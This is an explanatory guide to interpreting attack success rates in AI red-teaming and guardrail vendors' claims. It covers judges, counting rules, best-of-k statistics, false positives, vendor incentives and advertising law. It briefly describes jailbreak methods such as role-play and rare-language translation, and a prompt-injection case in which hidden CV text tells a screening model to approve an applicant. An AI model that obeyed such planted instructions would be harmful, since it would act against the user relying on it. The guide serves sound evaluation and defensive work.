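# Attack success rates in AI red-teaming vendors' marketing: how to read and compare them

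## What an attack success rate is

An attack success rate, or ASR, is the percentage of tests in which an attack made an AI system misbehave. Researchers use it to compare methods of attacking language models. Companies that sell adversarial testing of AI systems, or software to protect them, use it to show buyers how weak a model is or how well a product works. The rate depends on what the test asks the model to do, how the responses are judged and how many attempts the attacker gets, as well as on the model itself, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

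### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attack success rates come from tests called red teaming. The term comes from military exercises, where the red team plays the enemy, and computer security adopted it for people who attack a system on its owner's behalf. For AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. Some testers write their attacks by hand, while others have one model write the attacks and another score the results. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe their work as emulating real attacks on complete products, which goes further than scoring a bare model on a safety benchmark. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, so two vendors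 can sell very different work under the same name.

A jailbreak is an input written to get around a model's safety training so that the model complies with a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a weapon. The methods NIST catalogues include role-play, in which the user assigns the model a character that conflicts with its safety rules, and translation into a less common language, which the safety training may not have covered.

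In a prompt injection, the attacker may be someone other than the user. In what NIST calls the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. In the direct form, the user types the overriding instructions, and the attack differs little from a jailbreak.

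An ASR for jailbreaks cannot substitute for an ASR for prompt injections, even on the same model, because the two measure different outcomes. A jailbreak succeeds when the model writes something it should have withheld, and a prompt injection succeeds when the model does what an outsider wanted.

### One test, five elements

The arithmetic is a single division:

ASR = number of successes ÷ number of tests

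Sources disagree even about the denominator. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry consortium's test of eight models, divides the number of responses that violate its safety standard by the number of responses evaluated. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a guide from Promptfoo, which sells red-teaming tools, describes the rate as the fraction of attack attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that published rates generally count goals, and calls the name "attack success rate" misleading for that reason. A goal is one harmful request or outcome that the attacker wants, and the attacker may make several attempts at it.

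In an invented example, a vendor tests a bank's customer-service chatbot with 200 goals, each a harmful request such as help with a fraudulent loan application. It puts every request in the same role-play template and sends it five times, which yields 1,000 replies. The chatbot runs on one version of a commercial model, with the bank's system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before the user's first message) and no guardrail (a separate filter that screens inputs, outputs or actions). A second language model, the judge, checks every reply against written criteria and marks 90 of them as successes for the attacker. These successes are spread across 60 different goals. The vendor counts a goal as reached if at least one of its five attempts succeeded, so it announces an ASR of 60 ÷ 200, or 30%.

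Each row below alters one element of that test and leaves the other four alone.

| Element | In the invented test | One change | New ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 200 harmful requests | Drop 50 mild requests, of which the attack had reached 40 | 20 of 150 goals, 13% |
| Attack method and number of attempts | One role-play template, five attempts per goal | Make one attempt per goal | About 18 of 200 goals, 9% |
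| Target configuration | Bank's system prompt, no guardrail | Add a guardrail that blocks every success on 45 goals | 15 of 200 goals, 7.5% |
| Judge | A language model with written criteria | Count any reply that contains no refusal phrase | 150 of 200 goals, 75% |
| Counting rule | One success in five attempts is enough | Require three successes in five | 12 of 200 goals, 6% |

The underlying model is the same in every row, but the attack success rate ranges from 6% to 75%. Only the guardrail affects the bank's customers. The other four changes affect only what the vendor asked of the chatbot or how the vendor scored the results.

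Experiments on real models show swings at least as large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models, using the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked the replies for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 attempts as successes (96.0%), which ranked this attack first of the eight. A language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%), which ranked it last. Many of the apparent successes contained no answer. When the team read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

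The number of attempts mattered too. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for an attack that uses a fictional scenario. After Nguyen and colleagues changed how many tries each attack got and how the rewording search ran, the rewording attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional-scenario attack 66%. They did not repeat the full experiment, and two of the three models date from 2023, so these exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for a current commercial chatbot. But a gap of 144 successes to 4 is far too large to be due to chance.

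There is no standard definition of success. Maple and colleagues rebuilt published attacks for their benchmark and in some cases could not reproduce the rates in the original papers. One reason was that some papers counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, while others required a substantive attempt at an answer or an answer that fulfils the harmful request. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also lists three counting rules in use: averaging over all attempts at a goal, counting a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds, and counting it as reached if any of several variants of an attack succeeds. For the bank's chatbot, the same replies give an average of 90 ÷ 1,000, or 9%, and an any-attempt figure of 30%. A vendor may also have run only one variant of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a lone ASR is "not wrong" but is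 incomplete without the spread across the variants.

Even one organisation's figures may not be comparable from year to year. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks cut the share of safe responses from text models by 19.8 percentage points. In version 1.0, the drop was 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller drop as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

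### What the percentage is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, wrote a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, that sets out conditions under which two ASRs can be compared. The paper's predecessor, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, had concluded that ASRs generally should not be compared across time.

It begins with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on the standard one. The comparison is indisputable as a description of those patients. A doctor who calls the new treatment superior is also claiming that future patients would fare the same way, and that three-year survival is the right measure, whatever the side effects and the cost. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with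 three-year survival on the standard one, the comparison would be unfair however many patients they enrolled. Everyone who is alive after three years was also alive after two, so a new treatment no better than the standard one would still tend to look better.

An ASR is in the position of the survival rate. It is an estimate, from a limited number of tests, of an underlying probability, and a threat model defines what that probability is. In the version of Chouldechova and colleagues a threat model has three parts:

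- success criteria *s*, which state precisely what outputs count as undesirable;
- a goal distribution *D*, the whole population of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent;
- conditions *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The counting rule then settles the form of the probability. With one attempt per goal it is

α₁ = P( *s*(R) = 1 )

or the probability that the reply R to a request drawn at random from *D* meets the success criteria. With five attempts it is

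α₅ = P( *s*(R₁) = 1 or … or *s*(R₅) = 1 )

or the probability that at least one of five replies does. The vendor's 30% for the bank's chatbot is an estimate of α₅. A rival firm that sends the same requests once each is estimating α₁. For a given attack on a given system α₅ can never be the smaller of the two, just as two-year survival can never be lower than three-year survival.

Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, conceptual coherence, requires the two probabilities to be the same kind of quantity, so that a difference between them bears on the claim. A comparison meant to show that one model is safer than another should use the same success criteria, goals, attacker's conditions and counting rule for both models. The paper reports published work that fails this condition, including a comparison of a rate based on 392 attempts per goal with a rate based on one attempt per goal.

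The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must accurately measure the probability it is meant to estimate. A vendor can test only a list of requests, not every harmful request, and its judge can make mistakes. Including requests that no policy forbids can raise the rate, and a judge that errs more often on one model's replies than on another's can make two equally vulnerable models look different. A larger sample fixes neither problem. If the bank's 200 goals were a random draw, the 30% would have a margin of error of about six points each way. Using 20,000 goals would shrink that margin to less than one point, but a judge that mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones would keep making the same mistake.

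Accurate measurement does not make up for a bad definition. In the paper's example, a test could define misbehaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" and detect every case correctly, but it would not measure safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that running the identical test on every model, as a vendor may say it did, is neither enough for a valid comparison nor always required. If one model's developers included the test questions in its training data, the questions no longer measure the same thing in that model as in the others. And a fair assessment of toxic speech in English and in French needs one definition of toxic speech but two different sets of questions.

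The conditions are demanding, and outsiders often cannot check them. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that ASR definitions were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. They add that these problems usually cannot be corrected afterwards unless the testers logged their data in fine detail. At least one vendor, Promptfoo, endorses the paper. It puts the effect of measurement choices at 50 percentage points or more, and reports that it regularly cannot reproduce a paper's rate without reconstructing details that paper left out. Promptfoo is criticizing academic papers, and its own product lets customers set these choices explicitly, so agreeing does little harm to its business. It is still fair to expect vendors to publish enough detail for others to reproduce their rates.

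### When a single success is enough

The points above apply to rates, which much red teaming does not need. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", in which testers look for examples of bad behaviour, including unforeseen kinds, without estimating how common they are. If the bank's chatbot reveals another customer's balance even once, the bank has a flaw to fix, whether the trick works one time in three or one time in a thousand. That one reply also disproves any claim that the chatbot cannot be made to do this.

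A reported break has to be real, and a judge's mark is weak evidence of that by itself, because some replies marked as successes only translated the request back into English. A buyer should ask to see the output and the conditions under which the tester obtained it.

Nguyen and colleagues point out in their introduction that a successful attack demonstrates a vulnerability but doesn't establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. It also can't be used to rank models, because a vendor that publishes a successful attack on one model and none on a competing model may have tried harder on the first.

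## Identify what the vendor is claiming and what it sells

A vendor can use one attack success rate (ASR) to argue that a model is unsafe, that its own testers are good at breaking models, or that its protective product works. Each argument needs different evidence, and different testing mistakes would make each look stronger. Before checking how a vendor measured its ASR, a reader should write down which argument the vendor is making and what it sells.

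### Three claims from one percentage

In the invented test of a bank's chatbot, attacks reached 60 of 200 goals, an ASR of 30%, and a guardrail cut that to 15 goals, or 7.5%. The vendor could advertise those results in three ways:

- "This model is unsafe." The vendor presents the 30% as a fact about the chatbot. A firm that sells testing or guardrails gains if the rate is too high.
- "Our testers or tools are effective." The vendor presents the same 30% as a measure of its own skill. It again gains if the rate is too high, but now it also owes the reader a comparison with other attacks on the same chatbot and with the baseline rate, the share of goals reached by asking plainly.
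- "Our protection works." The vendor presents the 7.5%, or turns it round and advertises that 92.5% of attacks fail, although 70% failed before anyone installed the guardrail. It gains if the ASR is too low.

Both errors can inflate the improvement in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the judge counted harmless replies as successes for 30 of the 60 goals, and the guardrail then blocked all of those replies along with 15 real successes. The true ASR fell from 15% to 7.5%, so the guardrail stopped half of the successful attacks, but the vendor's figures show it stopping three quarters.

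NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company, made the first two claims together in June 2025, when it announced that its own jailbreak, the Echo Chamber attack, had broken leading models more than 90% of the time in categories "such as violence, hate speech, and illegal instructions". SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context* reports the company's results by category. Rates passed 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, and 80% for misinformation and self-harm. For profanity and illegal activity, SC Media gives only "more than 40%", so the announcement was wrong to list illegal instructions among the categories above 90%.

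The test was also small. TechBriefly's *Echo Chamber jailbreak exposes AI security blind spot* (2025) reports 200 attempts per model. If NeuralTrust spread them evenly, each category had 25 attempts, and a single reply would change its rate by four points. The results are decent evidence that the attack can work, but much weaker evidence for a general rate of 90%.

### Protection claims need a second number

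A guardrail that blocks every message detects 100% of attacks. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail blocks.

In July 2026 NeuralTrust tested its own jailbreak filter against those of Amazon and Microsoft on 10,800 jailbreak prompts and 10,800 harmless ones. It reported detecting 92.0% of the jailbreaks, against 74.1% for AWS Bedrock Guardrails and 33.0% for Azure Prompt Shields. NeuralTrust describes these results as "at matched false-positive rates", but its table shows that its filter blocked 2.3% of the harmless prompts, about 250 of them, while each rival blocked 0.0%, which after rounding means five at most. Even NeuralTrust's strictest published setting blocked 2.1%. Its filter might still lead at an equal false positive rate, but the company did not publish that comparison.

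The difference matters because real traffic is mostly harmless. If the same rates held at a bank that receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them attacks, NeuralTrust's filter would catch 92 attacks and block about 2,300 harmless messages. Amazon's would catch 74 attacks and block fewer than 50 harmless messages. Some banks would prefer NeuralTrust's filter, but others would prefer Amazon's despite its 18-point lower detection rate.

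NeuralTrust designed the test around its own attack categories. It acknowledges a "home-field advantage" and calls the comparison indicative, but also announces that it "leads both providers". It also reports 99.8% detection of instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other material, measured on examples held out from the dataset it used to train the filter. About 94% of the attacks in that test came from two sources, on which the filter scored 100%. The filter caught 81.1% of the 53 attacks planted in pages for browser agents.

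A publisher testing a rival's filter has the opposite incentive. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection for AI systems, so it gains if other companies' protection looks weak. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* reports tests of three cloud platforms' built-in filters, completed before 10 March 2025, using 123 malicious prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. The input filters blocked 53%, 91% and 92% of the malicious prompts.

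Unit 42 took some care to be fair. It set every filter to its strictest level and withheld the platforms' names, though without the names a buyer can't use the results to choose one. It also published the false positives. The filter with the best detection rate blocked 114 malicious prompts, two more than the runner-up, but it also blocked 131 harmless prompts, compared with the runner-up's six. Of those 131, 95 were mathematics questions.

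An attacker succeeds only if both the filter and the model fail, so none of these block rates converts directly into an ASR. The weakest filter let through 47% of the malicious prompts, but the models behind the filters often refused such prompts by themselves.

### Six claims side by side

The table below adds four publishers to NeuralTrust and Unit 42. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the networking company Cisco, reports attacks on 15 commercial models. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 a day after its launch. The security company CrowdStrike advertises a detection rate for Falcon Guardian, its protection for AI agents. Zscaler (2026), another security company, announced that it found critical flaws in every corporate AI system it tested. The tests covered 25 corporate environments, according to CIO Dive.

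| Published claim | What the publisher sells | Owner | Goals disclosed? | Attempts disclosed? | Judge disclosed? | Configuration disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang, May 2026: multi-turn ASRs from 7.89% to 88.30% | AI security software | Cisco | Partly: categories named, prompts chosen partly for high ASRs | Yes: 2,006 single-turn prompts per model, 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all | No: labelling declared out of scope | Mostly: models without system prompts or filters |
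| SPLX, August 2025: GPT-5 scores 11 overall with no system prompt | Red teaming, prompt hardening, guardrails | Zscaler, since November 2025 | Partly: categories only | Partly: over 1,000 scenarios per configuration | No | Partly: three set-ups named, prompts unpublished |
| Unit 42, tests to March 2025: filters block 53%, 91% and 92% | AI security products | Palo Alto Networks | Yes: 123 jailbreaks from a named benchmark, all known to have worked before | Yes: single-turn prompts, counts given | Yes: whether the filter blocked the prompt | Partly: strictest settings, platforms unnamed |
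| NeuralTrust, July 2026: filter detects 92.0% of jailbreaks | Guardrails, automated red teaming | Independent start-up | Partly: eight attack families, internal test set | Yes: 10,800 jailbreaks, 10,800 harmless prompts | Partly: labels follow the company's own categories | Yes: thresholds given |
| CrowdStrike, 2026: 99% detection of prompt attacks | Falcon Guardian | CrowdStrike | No | No | No | No |
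| Zscaler, January 2026: critical flaws in 100% of systems | AI security platform, red teaming | Zscaler | Not in the press release | Not in the press release | Not in the press release | Not in the press release |

CrowdStrike's 99% is the hardest of the six to use. The only support on the product page is a footnote that attributes the figure to "internal benchmark testing" and gives no false positive rate. Without that rate, buyers can't tell how much of their ordinary traffic the filter would also block.

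Zscaler's 100% is the share of tested systems that had at least one critical failure, however many attacks they had resisted first. According to CIO Dive, the failures included privacy violations, but also biased and off-topic replies. A reader who sees "100% of systems" in a headline will probably imagine stolen data, but some of the failures may not have involved any. The method note in Zscaler's press release describes nearly one trillion transactions of customer traffic, which are unrelated to the red team's result.

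Cisco discloses far more, but Conley and Chang don't give readers enough information to judge the success and failure labels. They took the labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them, and they put the mix of human and automated review outside the scope of their report. They warn that the ASR depends on that labelling and doesn't measure absolute harm.

SPLX's figure shows how a claim can change when the press repeats it. SPLX's overall score covers hallucinations and the promotion of competitors' products as well as jailbreaks. VentureBeat reported, citing SPLX and NeuralTrust, that GPT-5's "raw ASR hit 89%". That number is apparently 100 minus SPLX's score of 11, and SPLX never called it an ASR. VentureBeat put the 89% in a table of one-attempt ASRs beside 4.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a figure from a different company's attacks on the model in coding environments. The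 next row gives Claude 0% after 200 attempts, but that result comes from tests of computer use. In the same article, VentureBeat reported a rate of 63.0% in coding after 100 attempts. Anyone who wants to quote a vendor's figure should find the vendor's own publication first.

### Who owns the tester

The company that published a figure may no longer be the one that profits from it. Zscaler (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that it had acquired SPLX, so SPLX's earlier warning about GPT-5 now helps sell Zscaler's products.

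A vendor can also acquire a claim when it buys another company. CrowdStrike (2025) announced in September 2025 that it would buy Pangea, an AI security company, and credited Pangea's technology with "up to 99% efficacy" at a delay of under 30 milliseconds. CRN's *CrowdStrike Debuts AI Detection And Response* reported that CrowdStrike based its new AI protection product on the purchase. CrowdStrike now advertises 99% efficacy, without the "up to", at a delay of 100 milliseconds or less. It may have run a new test, or it may have dropped "up to" from the old claim. Outsiders can't tell which, because the footnotes to both claims cite internal testing.

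Promptfoo's position is different because its buyer, OpenAI, makes models. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, announced in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had agreed to be acquired. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the deal on 9 March 2026, and OpenAI said that once the deal was final it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. An independent testing company gains when every model looks weak, but one owned by a model developer has a reason to make its owner's models look strong and competitors' models look weak.

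Webster and D'Angelo promise that Promptfoo will stay open source and keep supporting many providers' models. Open code is a safeguard because anyone can check how the software counts successes, but readers can't learn from it which results a company chose to publish.

NeuralTrust still has its own name and investors. *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported its first large funding round in June. In September, NeuralTrust (2026) said its products include runtime protection and automated red teaming. The company can therefore gain from a high ASR when it attacks a customer's system and from a low one after it installs its guardrail.

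### An interest is a reason to check

A vendor's commercial interest helps a reader decide which errors to look for first, but it doesn't make the vendor's figure wrong. Vendors also pay for tests that might not otherwise happen. Conley and Chang sent more than 30,000 single-turn prompts to 15 models, which most customers couldn't afford to repeat, and published the results by model. They warned that their deliberately difficult prompts don't measure how often attacks happen in real life.

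Researchers with nothing to sell also make errors that flatter their own work, because they want their inventions to succeed and can easily make the tests too easy. VentureBeat describes an October 2025 paper in which researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. The defences' creators had mostly reported ASRs near zero, using fixed sets of attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke through most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

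Results that hurt the publisher deserve extra weight, because a company that wanted only flattering numbers would have left them out. In SPLX's table, GPT-5 scored 57 overall with a basic system prompt and 55 with the hardened prompt that SPLX sells. Yet SPLX announced that its hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". NeuralTrust reports that its jailbreak filter caught only 75% of one family of attacks. It also reports that its strictest setting caught 88.6% of toxic language, slightly more than the 88.1% caught by Amazon's most sensitive setting.

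Promptfoo goes further and argues against the metric its own industry favours. Its guide lists nine questions to ask about any published ASR, covering the unit counted, the number of attempts, early stopping, the model's settings, the prompts, the harm policy, the judge, the averaging method and the baseline rate. If a publication leaves them unanswered, Promptfoo advises treating its ASR as "directional, not comparable". The guide also promotes Promptfoo's own judges and attack tools without publishing error rates for either. The questions are still good, and a buyer can ask Promptfoo the same ones.

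### What advertising law asks

In the United States, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must also have at least the level of proof it claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has applied these rules to ordinary products for decades and now applies them to AI.

In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as "98 percent" accurate without adequate support. Independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, about what guessing would achieve if half the texts were AI-written. The FTC alleged that Workado had marketed the detector for general use, although the underlying model was effective only on academic writing.

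Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order forbids the company to make claims about how well such products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify customers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* adds that the company must file annual compliance reports for four years.

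The order binds only Workado, but the case closely resembles guardrail marketing. A filter's detection rate on the vendor's own test prompts may be accurate and still mislead a bank whose customers write differently. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the standard of evidence for AI performance claims to be still developing, but expects it to require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A buyer can reasonably ask a vendor that advertises a 99% detection rate for the test report it held when it first published the claim.

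Competitors can also sue under the Lanham Act, a US federal statute, over false advertising that harms their business. In *Castrol v. Quaker State*, a 1992 case about motor oil, a federal appeals court held that when an ad says tests prove a claim, a challenger can win by showing that the tests don't establish it, without having to prove the claim false. On that reasoning, a comparison "at matched false-positive rates" would be open to challenge if the rates didn't match, even if the advertiser's filter were better.

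European rules have similar effects. The UK's advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The EU directive on misleading and comparative advertising protects business customers and lets courts or authorities demand evidence that a factual claim is accurate. It also requires comparisons with a competitor to cover features that are relevant, representative and verifiable, but a comparison is hard to verify when the test set is unpublished. All of these rules apply most clearly to product pages and advertisements, and less clearly to a technical report that ends with a sales pitch.

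Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the seller's consent, which can limit independent checks of a vendor's claims. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s. A buyer that plans to publish its own test of a guardrail should look for such a clause before signing, while it can still negotiate.

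## Count the attempts behind the percentage

A high attack success rate (ASR) may only mean that the testers made many attempts. Before using an ASR, a reader needs to know what the testers counted and how many attempts they allowed.

### Attempts, goals and scenarios

The vendor in the invented bank test can truthfully report an ASR of 9% per attempt or 30% per goal from the same replies. It will probably choose 30% if it sells red teaming and 9% if it sells guardrails.

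Tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser, often count scenarios instead of goals. A scenario is a staged task that contains an attack, such as summarising an inbox in which one email contains the attacker's instructions. If the attacker wants one harmful outcome in each scenario, counting scenarios is the same as counting goals. But a vendor that advertises "1,000 scenarios" might mean 100 goals with ten attempts each, so a buyer should ask how many different goals were tested.

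Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports success rates for prompt injections against browser agents, both per attempt and per scenario. The attacker wrote ten attacks for each of 389 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, 20.45% of attempts succeeded, but 54.24% of scenarios had at least one success. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 0.29% and 2.06%. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model viewed, which is sensible because an agent that never opens the page containing an attack hasn't been tested against it.

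### The best-of-k formula

Suppose an attack on one goal succeeds with probability p each time, and no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The best-of-k ASR, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is the remainder:

best-of-k ASR = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Promptfoo works this out for an attack that succeeds 1% of the time:

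| Attempts per goal (k) | Best-of-k ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98% |

The attack is equally feeble in every row.

The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on attacks that rely on repeated sampling, warns that a best-of-k figure is meaningless if they don't. Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a tester sends one unchanged message 50 times at temperature zero, the model may return the same reply 50 times, which amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies per goal by the number of attempts. The typical result in its main experiments was 0.97 or higher.

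A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. Replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fifty attempts with the same prompt can therefore give an attacker many more distinct replies, and so more chances to succeed, on one model than on another.

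### Why one rate can't be converted into another

The formula can convert a one-shot ASR into a best-of-10 ASR only if every goal is equally hard to reach. In that case, a reader could put one vendor's one-shot ASR of 5% into the formula, get 40%, and compare that with another vendor's best-of-10 ASR. The three invented sets of goals below all have a one-shot ASR of 5%.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 5% | Half at 9.9%, half at 0.1% | A tenth at 50%, the rest at 0% |
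|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% | 10% |
| 392 | Almost 100% | 66% | 10% |

In the last column, ten attempts reach nearly all the goals the attack can ever reach, so further attempts add little. A one-shot ASR is an average across goals and doesn't show how the odds of success vary between them.

If attempts at each goal are independent, the formula gives the highest possible best-of-k ASR for a given one-shot rate, which occurs when all goals have equal odds of success. The lowest possible value is the one-shot rate. A one-shot ASR of 5% is therefore compatible with any best-of-10 ASR from 5% to 40%, a range too wide to rank two products.

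Promptfoo also gives the formula in reverse, to recover the success rate per attempt from a best-of-k figure:

p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/k)

According to the paper, this calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. When the odds differ between goals, the result is too low, sometimes by a lot.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, which operates a computer through its screen, show how far off the conversion can be. With extended thinking (longer reasoning before acting) and no extra safeguards, the ASR was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the ASR at 200 would have been almost exactly 100%. Running the formula backwards from 78.6% gives 0.8% per attempt, less than a twentieth of the measured 17.8%.

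The 200 attempts weren't independent, because the attacker, a tool called Shade from the security company Gray Swan, refined its attacks as it went. That should have helped it succeed, so the rate probably fell short of 100% because some scenarios were much harder than others. All the 200-attempt rates in that set of results are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test almost certainly had 14 scenarios. If so, 78.6% means that Shade succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed all 200 times in each of the other three.

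In the same test, Sonnet 4.5's one-attempt ASR was 41.8% with extended thinking and 19.0% without, but both versions reached 92.9% at 200 attempts. Anthropic cautions that Shade was optimised against Claude in simplified scenarios, so real-world rates would likely be lower.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports attempts and scenarios side by side for new rounds of these tests. The table compares results from both cards with the results expected under equal odds. All the card results are for models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards.

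| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios reached | Prediction from equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser | 10 | 20.45% | 54.24% | 90% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% | 2.9% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 66% |

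The two Opus 5 rows have nearly the same success rate per attempt and the same number of attempts, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the computer-use scenarios. The 0.54% amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that one computer-use scenario. The attacks worked about 7.5% of the time there and never in the other 13, so the average doesn't describe any of the 14 scenarios well.

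### What a vendor can calculate from its logs

A vendor that recorded how often each goal gave way doesn't need to guess at smaller values of k. If a goal gave way in c of n recorded attempts, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging over all goals gives the best-of-k ASR for any k up to n. Suppose that 42 of the bank's goals gave way once in five attempts, six gave way twice and 12 gave way three times. The ASR is then 9% for one attempt, 16% for two, 21% for three, 26% for four and 30% for five. A buyer comparing this vendor with one that made two attempts per goal should use the 16%. The calculation treats the attempts as interchangeable, so it doesn't suit an attacker that learns as it goes.

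Estimating the success rate for more attempts than were recorded requires a model of how the odds vary between requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each request, the success rate rose as fast as the best-of-k formula predicts. The average over all requests rose far more slowly because a minority of requests were very resistant. The exception was Meta's small Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken on every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no resistant requests left to slow the rise in its average.

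Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this pattern into a forecast. They fit a curve, the Beta distribution, to the spread of odds across goals. From it they take a number α, which is small when many goals are close to unbreakable. The ASR at a large number of attempts N then follows from the ASR at a smaller number n:

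ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose an attack reaches 40% of goals within 100 attempts per goal. The formula predicts that it will reach 76% within 1,000 attempts if α is 0.4, but only 52% if α is 0.1. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the ASR at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

They also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the higher one-shot ASR had fallen behind the other by the fifteenth attempt. A vendor that tests several attacks can choose the number of attempts, k, at which its own attack looks best.

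Forecasts like this are still estimates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow the clean mathematical law behind them, and attributes some of the reported patterns to limited dataset size. If a vendor advertises an ASR at 10,000 attempts, a buyer should ask whether the vendor made 10,000 attempts or extrapolated from 100.

### Ask plainly, just as many times

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which Generation Exploitation, a method that varies a model's sampling settings, got 392 attempts at each goal and a rival attack got one. The method's inventors reported an ASR of 89% for it on Meta's Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the rival, an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The 392 attempts consisted of eight under each of 49 settings. The rival's search had produced 500 versions of its string for each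 goal, so the inventors could have tested 392 of those as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings mattered by drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings became more random. Most of the method's apparent power came from repeated attempts. Randomness lowered the odds of success for many requests but raised them slightly above zero for others, and 49 attempts are enough to turn many of those small chances into successes.

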